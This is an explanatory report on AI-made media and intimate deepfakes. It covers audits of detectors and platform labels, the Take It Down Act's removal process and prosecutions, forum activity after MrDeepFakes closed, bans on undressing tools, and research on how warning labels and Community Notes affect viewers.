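In August, after both laws had taken effect, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the public detectors that generator companies were supposed to provide. They examined 13 companies whose tools were popular enough to meet California's original threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

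The companies complied poorly with a fairly easy requirement, since they only had to detect marks they had designed or chosen themselves. But the result doesn't show how unreliable the other five detectors were, because missing a single image ruled out a perfect score. Companies without a detector also weren't necessarily breaking European law, because older systems still had until December and the code of practice lets a company publish a specification that others can use to build one. California's law had no such extension in August.

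A voter who receives a suspicious picture seldom knows which generator made it, and may have to upload it to several companies' watermark detectors. Content Credentials are more convenient because one program can check signatures from every company that follows the standard. If the credential has been lost, though, the voter still has to try each company's detector.

The census tested detectors, not the labels that people see in their feeds. Indicator's last published audit of those labels predates both laws, so it can't show whether the laws have improved the labels. Repeating the audit in early 2027 would be especially useful, because California's platform duties will have started by then.

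### Weak technology or weak adoption

The March audit suggests that adoption was the main problem for ordinary uploads. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI file, so the technology can work on a large platform when the AI developer and the platform both support it. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they make it a priority.

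He may be underestimating the work involved. Platforms have to handle several versions of the standard, and their apps may process the same file differently. SB 1000's findings describe provenance technology as "still developing", according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026) reports experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could weaken enforcement in Europe. Meta is concerned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people.

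These difficulties do not explain why Meta left credentials off its own images while helping to run the organisation that promotes them. In the 2025 audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, asked companies to name specific technical obstacles so that others could help solve them. The companies that responded to Indicator said only that labelling was a work in progress and would improve.

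Technical limits matter more when the file has changed before it reaches the platform. A test could distinguish them from poor adoption by uploading each picture as an original file, a re-saved copy and a screenshot. If a platform labelled the originals but not the screenshots, the problem would be the technology rather than adoption. Labelling neither would suggest poor adoption. The European code's second layer, a watermark, should help with screenshots, but only on platforms that check for watermarks as well as metadata.

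### What perfect labelling would miss

Platforms can label only content from generators that add a mark, even if they read every mark. Cui and colleagues' detector attributed about two thirds of the sexual deepfake videos they collected from 4chan to Wan. If the copies of Wan that these users run add no marks, perfect labelling would reach at most about a third of those videos. From January, California will ban websites from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures. The ban could make such models harder to find, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded, and users have moved banned models to other sites before.

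Labels would also miss deception that doesn't involve AI, such as a real photo of ballots with a false caption. The photo might have a valid credential from the camera, and some viewers could wrongly think this confirms the caption.

A genuine photo that someone has only retouched can also end up with an AI label. The European code encourages generators to record what kind of change they made, so platforms could tell viewers that AI removed an object instead of marking the picture as AI-made. More detailed labels would be more accurate, but they take longer to read, and people scrolling through a feed may skip them.

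Some deepfakes achieve their purpose even when they are labelled. The Republican advertisement that imitated James Talarico already carried the words "AI-generated", so a perfect labelling system would have added nothing. Whether a platform shows a label is a separate question from how much the label changes what viewers believe. Labelling an intimate deepfake also doesn't take it offline.

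## Removing intimate deepfakes under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made publishing intimate deepfakes a federal crime in the United States. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing them when the person shown demands it, so the platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026.

### The crime and the removal duty

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without that person's consent, if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. It doesn't cover images that are a matter of public concern or that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three when the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish an intimate deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months.

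The Act covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Publishing a crude fake or a cartoon isn't a crime under this law, even though it can still humiliate its subject. The condition could also become a loophole, since a defendant might argue that a visible "AI-generated" label makes a picture distinguishable from a real one.

The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery. Email and broadband providers are exempt. After receiving a valid request, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 in penalties per violation.

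### One request from report to removal

Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a woman on a social network she doesn't use. She first has to find the platform's removal form. The FTC expects platforms to make requests easy for both users and non-users, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). She signs the form and gives her contact details, a link to the post and a brief statement that she did not consent to its publication. She doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake, because the removal duty covers real images too.

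The 48 hours start when the platform receives the valid request. The platform checks the request, removes the post and searches for copies. According to WilmerHale, it should also keep records and block new uploads of the picture. If the picture is still up after 48 hours, she can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. Her complaint may lead the FTC to act against the platform, but it doesn't remove the picture.

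Even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act too late to prevent most of the views. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that online content peaks within 30 hours. If a woman finds the picture a day after it is posted and reports it immediately, the platform can lawfully leave it up until 72 hours after posting.

### Hash matching and StopNCII

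Platforms look for copies by matching perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar. The kind of hash in a Content Credential is unsuitable because changing one pixel produces a different hash.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest, which gives 64 digits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their digits differ. A resized copy might differ from the original in 3 positions, while unrelated pictures typically differ in about 32. If the platform treats 10 or fewer differences as a match, it will catch the resized copy but may miss a cropped or mirrored one, which can differ in more than 10 positions. A higher limit would catch more edited copies but also block more unrelated pictures.

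StopNCII is a free service that lets adults use hash matching on several platforms at once. The user selects an image on their phone or computer, and software on the device calculates its hash. StopNCII receives only the hash, which it shares with participating companies so that they can block matching uploads without a separate report for each copy. Li and colleagues call this a partial solution because people can edit a picture and upload it again.

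Deepfakes are harder to block because the hash list contains only pictures that someone has already found. An AI tool that receives the same source photo twice can produce two nudes with different poses and backgrounds. The second has a different hash and won't match the list, so an offender who loses one image can replace it within minutes. A victim also needs a copy of a picture before she can hash it. Someone who took an intimate photo of herself may still have the original, but the subject of a deepfake often doesn't know it exists until other people have seen it.

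Under the Take It Down Act, a removal request covers identical copies of a fake but not new fakes of the same person, so the victim has to find each new one and file another request. A platform could search for the victim's face instead, but it would have to run facial recognition on everyone's uploads and would also find the victim's ordinary photos.

### X's response to reports in 2024

Before the Act, people could report intimate images to X under its policy on nonconsensual nudity or, if they owned the copyright, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. To compare the two routes, Li and colleagues generated 50 realistic nude images of people who don't exist, posted them on X and reported 25 through each route, posing as the people shown.

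X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the other group, it removed none of the 25 images in three weeks and took no action against the accounts.

Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The images were similar and the researchers limited the reach of every post, so the reporting route is the best explanation. The result is weaker evidence of how often X ignored real victims, whose images may have attracted more views and reports. It also covers only one platform at one time.

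In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li concludes: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Copyright was a poor substitute for a privacy law, however, because the copyright in a photo usually belongs to the person who took it, and a claimant has to provide her full name and address. The Take It Down Act gives her a legal claim regardless of who took the photo. The audit is therefore a good reason to expect faster removals on X under the new law, but it can't show that they have happened.

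### Forms, warning letters and prosecutions since May 2026

A week before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties (FTC, 2026). Indicator checked 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May for its article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. It found a way to report intimate deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky, for example, put the option under "Adult content" and appeared to require an account.

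In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They found that definitions and categories varied between services, and that most services kept a reported image visible instead of hiding it as a precaution. They also criticised designs that hide the image from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else.

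These reviews examined forms and policies but didn't test whether a report leads to removal. Repeating the 2024 audit would test this most directly. Platforms already have much of the necessary data, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to include it in their transparency reports. Useful figures would include the share of valid requests that a platform met within 48 hours, how many requests it rejected, and how many removals it later reversed.

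Shortly after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 undressing websites, which it did not publicly name, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC told the companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for requesting removals (FTC, 2026). Requiring a removal process is a weak remedy, because a site could add a form and keep undressing people in photos, and most of those people would never learn that they had anything to report. The threat of penalties may still persuade some operators to leave the business.

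Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act against individuals. The first person convicted was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). The Act's sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, presented his guilty plea as a success for their law in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. But most of that term probably reflects his other crimes, since the Act's maximum is two or three years per offence. Strahler had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, so a refusal from any one developer would hardly have slowed him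 down.

The charges against two men arrested in May are a better test because they rest on the Act itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that the albums drew millions of views. Arturo Hernandez allegedly published about 113 albums showing some 50 women, including some who weren't public figures. Both men are presumed innocent. The alleged posts go back to the day the Act became law, so if the allegations are true, a year of criminal liability deterred neither man.

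In June, US authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. It was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the US authorities, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The seizure blocked access to far more images than individual requests could have removed in the same time. An operator can move files to a new address, but the arrest and the seizure of cryptocurrency made that harder here.

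### Wrongful removals

Some groups that help victims also have reservations about the Act. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, warns that the law has no safeguards against false complaints. Harlan and colleagues explain that platforms are also immune from claims over content they remove in good faith, so people may have no remedy if a platform removes their lawful pictures.

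Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. If a moderator thinks there is a 5% chance that leaving up a disputed picture would violate the Act, the expected penalty for leaving it up is up to 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650, while removing it in good faith creates no liability. Pfefferkorn fears that people will use false reports against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. Trump added to the worry about political speech when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be uneven, with X facing few consequences because of its closeness to the administration.

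The Act includes some protection against wrongful removal requests. A request must be signed and include a statement of good faith, and platforms are immune for removing content only where the facts make unlawful publication apparent. But the exception for matters of public concern applies only to the criminal provisions, so a politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy picture even if publishing it was not a crime.

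The best argument for removing reported pictures before reviewing them is that a platform can restore a lawful picture a few days later, but if it leaves an intimate one up during the review, other users may save and share it. This justifies removing pictures quickly, but not making the removal final. US copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest a removal, and Congress could add a similar step here without extending the 48-hour deadline. There are no good figures yet on how common false reports are.

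The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative also objects that the law exempts sites whose operators select the content themselves, but the exemption doesn't apply to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery.

Another objection is that the law leaves too much work to victims. Li told Hindi that victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear elsewhere. They also can't report images they can't see, and Indicator notes that many intimate deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages. If 60% of the deepfakes of one woman were on platforms that obey the law and she found half of those, her requests would remove only 30% of the total.

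### Three forums after MrDeepFakes closed

Some sites attract intimate deepfakes because they remove very little. One of these, MrDeepFakes, grew out of a Reddit deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned the community in February 2018, and many of its members moved to the new site, according to Ding and colleagues. MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The site said that a critical service provider had withdrawn, but nobody has confirmed that the provider did so because of the law.

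Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one shock and studied what happened on three other forums. One was 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where 86.1% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for a sexual fake of a real person, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. The researchers call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and, where possible, contributors who had not posted in the previous two months.

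A simple before-and-after count could mislead, because a whole forum may be growing for unrelated reasons. They therefore used a method called synthetic control, which estimates how a deepfake section would have developed without the shock. It combines other pornographic sections of the same forum, with weights chosen to match the deepfake section's past as closely as possible:

expected posts = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

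The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a mix of 60% of one section and 40% of another tracked the deepfake section closely before the shock. If those sections later have 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, the expected number for the deepfake section is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800. If it actually has 1,100, the estimated effect is 300 extra posts.

To see whether such a gap could be a coincidence, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if the shock had hit that one. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the shock. First place for the deepfake section means that its prediction worsened more than any other section's.

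| Forum section | Measure | Average weekly difference from prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
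| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Activity therefore rose on all three forums in the sections most closely tied to AI. The large number for 4chan is weaker evidence than it seems, because with ten sections to compare, a section unaffected by the shock would still rank first a tenth of the time. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, and some sections may have recovered faster than others.

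It is much less certain that the law and the closure caused the increases. On Website A, activity began to rise in mid-March, over a month before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline that month for platforms to assess illegal content. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to 16 March, the estimated increase hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, which shows that the growth was real but not what caused it.

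Better AI tools are another possible explanation. They would increase posts in the deepfake sections but leave ordinary pornography mostly unchanged, so the difference would look like an effect of the shock when measured against a synthetic control built from ordinary pornography. The tags on Website B add doubt because users choose them. Some may have started to label celebrity fakes as "AI-generated" to attract less attention, and that section may also include pictures of invented people.

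The researchers describe the pattern mainly as displacement, but users leaving MrDeepFakes probably account for only part of it. By their figures, that site had 48,734 posts over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Even if it was twice as busy by the end and every post moved to Website A, this would explain only about a third of the increase there. The rest must have come from elsewhere or from new activity.

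The study provides good evidence that a new criminal law and the loss of a leading site did not reduce activity on these three forums. Medeiros and colleagues found a similar lack of concern on 4chan and Reddit, where many users knew about the laws but did not expect them to matter. The three-forum study can't show whether the removal duty works, because its data end almost eight months before that duty began. No one had been convicted under the Act by then either, so users had little reason to fear it.

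The duty may also achieve little on these forums. Website A appears to ignore removal requests and has infrastructure linked to Belize. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. Website B seems to honour at least some requests. Mainstream platforms have more to lose from FTC penalties, so the Act could succeed there even if activity on these forums keeps growing.

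### Action against undressing tools

Stopping the tools would help people who can't be helped by a removal request, including the women in Minneapolis, whose images apparently never went online. It could also reduce abuse in schools. Medeiros and colleagues report that students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used undressing tools on classmates since 2023.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024, and in June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly advertised undressing apps on its platforms. Lawsuits can shut down particular services, but operators abroad may ignore the suits or reopen under a new name. Ding and colleagues report that state attorneys general have also written to search engines and payment processors.

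Another way to limit undressing services is to restrict their advertising. They recruit customers through social media advertisements and referral links on sites such as Reddit and X. Apple and Google ban undressing apps, but a Tech Transparency Project study in April 2026 found that the companies' own search and advertising systems still directed people to them. The apps in that study had earned more than $122 million, according to Harlan and colleagues. The Take It Down Act doesn't require companies to stop promoting such apps.

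Minnesota's ban covers advertising and also forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users undress an identifiable person in a picture, as Mai and colleagues explain. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which should protect traditional photo editors. Texas has a narrower rule for child abuse material, prohibiting AI systems only if their developers' sole intent was to produce it. A general-purpose chatbot such as Grok would probably fall outside that rule and the similar one in England and Wales, but Minnesota's law depends on what a service lets people do.

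This explains why xAI sued to block the law in July 2026, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. xAI has an obvious interest in the outcome after January's flood of sexualised images, but its legal argument could still be right. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both undressing apps and Grok's images but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. He also thinks a badly drafted ban lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech.

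The law's breadth makes it harder to evade. If it covered only apps built solely for undressing people, an operator could add a few harmless features and call the product a photo editor. A compromise would require reasonable safeguards from general-purpose services and ban only tools that their operators design or advertise for undressing people. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, but a developer would not break the law every time a user got past a good filter.

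A US Senate bill that passed committee in May 2026 would require intelligence agencies to check whether the AI models they buy have safeguards against making intimate images of adults or children, according to Harlan and colleagues. This could influence large developers that want government contracts, but it would give operators of undressing sites no reason to change.

The European Union's ban on AI undressing tools took effect in early December 2026, too recently to show results. Like Minnesota's law, it targets the tool and doesn't depend on a victim finding the picture. Researchers could get an early indication of its effect by comparing traffic to the main undressing sites from Europe with traffic from countries without a ban. They would have to account for people who use a VPN, which hides a visitor's location, or run an open-weight model at home.

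## What viewers do with warning labels and Community Notes

X left the fake Catherine Connolly bulletin online with a "manipulated media" label, which could help only if it changed what viewers believed. Audits have counted how often platforms label AI content, but those counts can't show how a label affects the people who read it. Researchers have tested this by randomly choosing who gets a warning and then asking everyone what they believe.

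### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made two new deepfakes, so no participant could have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official appears to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. In the other, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat.

Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. A control group watched the Carter video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. The participants then rated the person's guilt and explained their answers. The table gives the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

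| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, generic warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession covered by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 175 | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 275 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 223 | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the unlabelled deepfake raised the share of people who relied on the video by 76 percentage points over the control group, and the specific warning removed about half of that increase (39 points). The groups were small. Only 34 people in that experiment saw the deepfake with the specific warning, so the 47.1% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points. But results were fairly similar in all three experiments. Across them, 84 of the 159 people who read the specific warning (53%) still relied on the video.

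About half of the warned participants who said that the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the video's influence.

A more serious problem is that Carter is fictional, so participants may have treated his confession as part of a story, much as a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

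*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up involving the same two researchers, reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness sought publicity and had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

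The results are unlikely to be due to chance with samples this large, but the case was fictional. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so it was reasonable for participants to remain a little suspicious. In one respect, the experiments probably make labels look more effective than they are, because participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video began, whereas a small label in a busy feed is much easier to miss.

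There is some evidence of the same effect on political reputations. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which deepfakes lowered support for the targeted candidates even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

Warnings can also discredit real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that the real Carter video was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The generic warning lowered guilt ratings for both the real and the fake video without making people more likely to think either was a deepfake. It made people more suspicious but didn't help them tell real videos from fake ones, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise platforms not to use generic warnings.

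### "AI-generated" and "misleading"

A process label describes how someone made a picture, for example with AI. A harm label warns that the picture may deceive. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans, using AI images that had already misled people online.

In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. That would move a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of belief among people who saw no label. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the "manipulated" and "false" labels made them less willing to share it. In the second experiment, labeling the image both AI-generated and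 potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest drop of any wording.

Harm labels therefore seem to work better against deception, but they are harder to apply because someone has to check a post's claim before calling it misleading. A platform can add a process label automatically when it finds a watermark or a Content Credential. The marking rules in Europe and California mainly supply information for process labels, which had the weaker effect in the first experiment.

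Harm labels such as "misleading" may not reduce belief more than "AI-generated" labels do. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany and asked whether the pictured events had happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, each label lowered belief in AI images by about 0.09. However, the "misleading" label also included a note in small print that the post contained AI-generated media, so the study did not test the harm warning on its own.

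*From AI labels to trust* tested labels on AI videos and found that the labels made the videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports that other research did find less engagement with labelled content, and adds that this gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

Labels that disclose how content was made seem weakest against written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the message, and others that a human expert had. Although 92% of them believed the label, it did not significantly affect how much their views changed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of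 online content* (2025), a survey of British adults, similarly found that a label had no significant effect on support for a policy, though it made an article seem less accurate.

This difference makes sense. A fake photograph persuades people by seeming to record an event, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value as evidence. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes, however, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

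### Doubt about true posts and trust in unlabelled ones

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States to judge news posts with all four combinations of true or false claims and AI or human-made images. Some groups saw AI labels, while the control group saw none.

The labels slightly helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of these posts when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. In the groups with labels, people were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it describes only the image.

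To measure discrimination, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard formula:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means that someone can't tell true from false. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels, which is roughly equivalent to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones. With labels it was 0.41, roughly equivalent to believing 40% and 25%. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels intended to help people recognise misinformation should have raised d′. Most participants liked the labels anyway, and 76% wanted them on real social media.

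*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants, also found that labels made people less likely to believe political news posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because viewers assume that a platform would have marked anything artificial. Researchers call this the implied-truth effect. In the German experiment, only half of the AI images shown to the labelled groups had labels. Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019 on the same 0-to-1 scale, about a fifth of the direct effect.

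Much of that increase may be harmless or even useful. Belief in real photographs rose slightly, by 0.024. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their sample was too small to distinguish the two increases reliably.

Even a small effect matters when most fakes have no label. If L is the share of AI fakes that a platform labels, the average change in belief across all of them is:

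change = −0.09 × L + 0.019 × (1 − L)

With half of the fakes labelled, average belief falls by about 0.036. If fewer than about 17% are labelled, the gain in credibility for the unlabelled fakes outweighs the loss for the labelled ones. With the smaller estimate of that gain, 0.011, the break-even point is about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI posts in Indicator's March audit, which is between the two break-even points, so its labels may have had almost no net effect on belief in AI fakes. This is a rough guide, because people who rarely see labels may read less into a missing one.

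### How Community Notes selects a note

Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact-checks, addresses the claim a post makes. A note can correct a false caption on a real photograph or explain that a video is a deepfake. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's for helpfulness, and X shows a note only if its score passes a threshold.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide. X instead uses what it calls a bridging-based algorithm, which favours notes that people with different views both find helpful. It estimates each rater's position from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. In simplified form, the model predicts each rating as:

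rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The software calculates the numbers that best fit all the ratings at once. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes that support to slant. Only support that slant can't explain counts towards the note's helpfulness.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, with 80 raters at position −1 and 20 at position +1. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. This example omits the first two terms to keep the arithmetic short.

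| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Total | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0.7 |

For note A, helpfulness minus slant must equal 1 and helpfulness plus slant must equal 0, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is −0.5. Both groups rated note B positively 70% of the time, so its helpfulness is 0.7 and its slant is 0. With a threshold of 0.6, X would display only note B, even though note A has more supporters.

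This makes it hard for one side to use notes against the other. But the algorithm measures agreement rather than accuracy, so X would not display note A even if it correctly debunked a rumour that the smaller group wanted to believe.

### Half the reposts, too late

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them (16.9%). The study used synthetic control to estimate how each of these posts would have spread without its note, building the comparison from posts with similar histories whose proposed notes never appeared.

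After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than expected over the next two days. An earlier experiment by X found that notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. The effect on total reposts can be larger because a person who decides not to repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed.

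Measured over the whole life of the post, the reductions were much smaller, at 11.6% for reposts, 13.3% for likes and 5.5% for views. The reason is simple arithmetic:

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note appears

Dividing 11.6% by 46.1% gives about 25%, so about three quarters of the reposts had already happened by the time the average note appeared. The results by speed show the same pattern.

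| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The fast and slow groups may differ in other ways, so speed might not explain the whole pattern. In the slowest group, views and replies grew faster than expected after the notes appeared, perhaps because the notes drew attention to old posts.

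Later estimates of the delay are similar. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 15.3 hours before a post receives its first helpful note, and a mean of 65.7 hours because some notes take many days. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours and an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. If reposting kept halving at that rate, about 13% of a post's reposts would still be to come after 18.1 hours. A note that stopped 46.1% of those would prevent about 6% of all the reposts, compared with about 37% if it appeared after two hours.

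Most proposed Community Notes never appear. Among about 30,000 notes on health posts, 87.9% never received enough ratings for a verdict, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025). In that study, the median wait for a post's first proposed note was 10.4 hours, and voting added another 7.2 hours. Writing notes faster would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Notes have a small overall effect because few posts get them and they arrive late. If all 40,078 posts had been equally misleading and equally popular, displaying notes on 16.9% of them and cutting those posts' reposts by 11.6% would have reduced reposts across the group by only about 2%. Some of the posts were probably accurate, so the loss from missing notes is uncertain. But the group also excludes every misleading post for which nobody proposed a note.

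Notes that raised concerns about altered media, which includes deepfakes, were among the most effective at reducing reposts, and notes worked better on posts with pictures or video than on text-only posts. But *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that anger in replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, though some of this may be directed at the person who posted the falsehood.

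### Faster notes

X now lets AI programs propose notes, but people still decide which ones appear. Arora and colleagues cite a field test in which raters preferred AI-written notes to human-written ones on the same posts. Using AI should shorten the wait for a note to be proposed, but it gives the same volunteers more notes to rate.

Another way to save time is to reuse notes that have already passed. X does this for matching images and videos, which suits deepfakes because one fake often appears in many posts. Arora and colleagues tested whether this could also work for written claims on another platform. They searched Bluesky for 340 claims that had received notes on X during one week in May 2026 and found 140 of them, in 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 48% of these matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post went up, so the correction could have appeared immediately.

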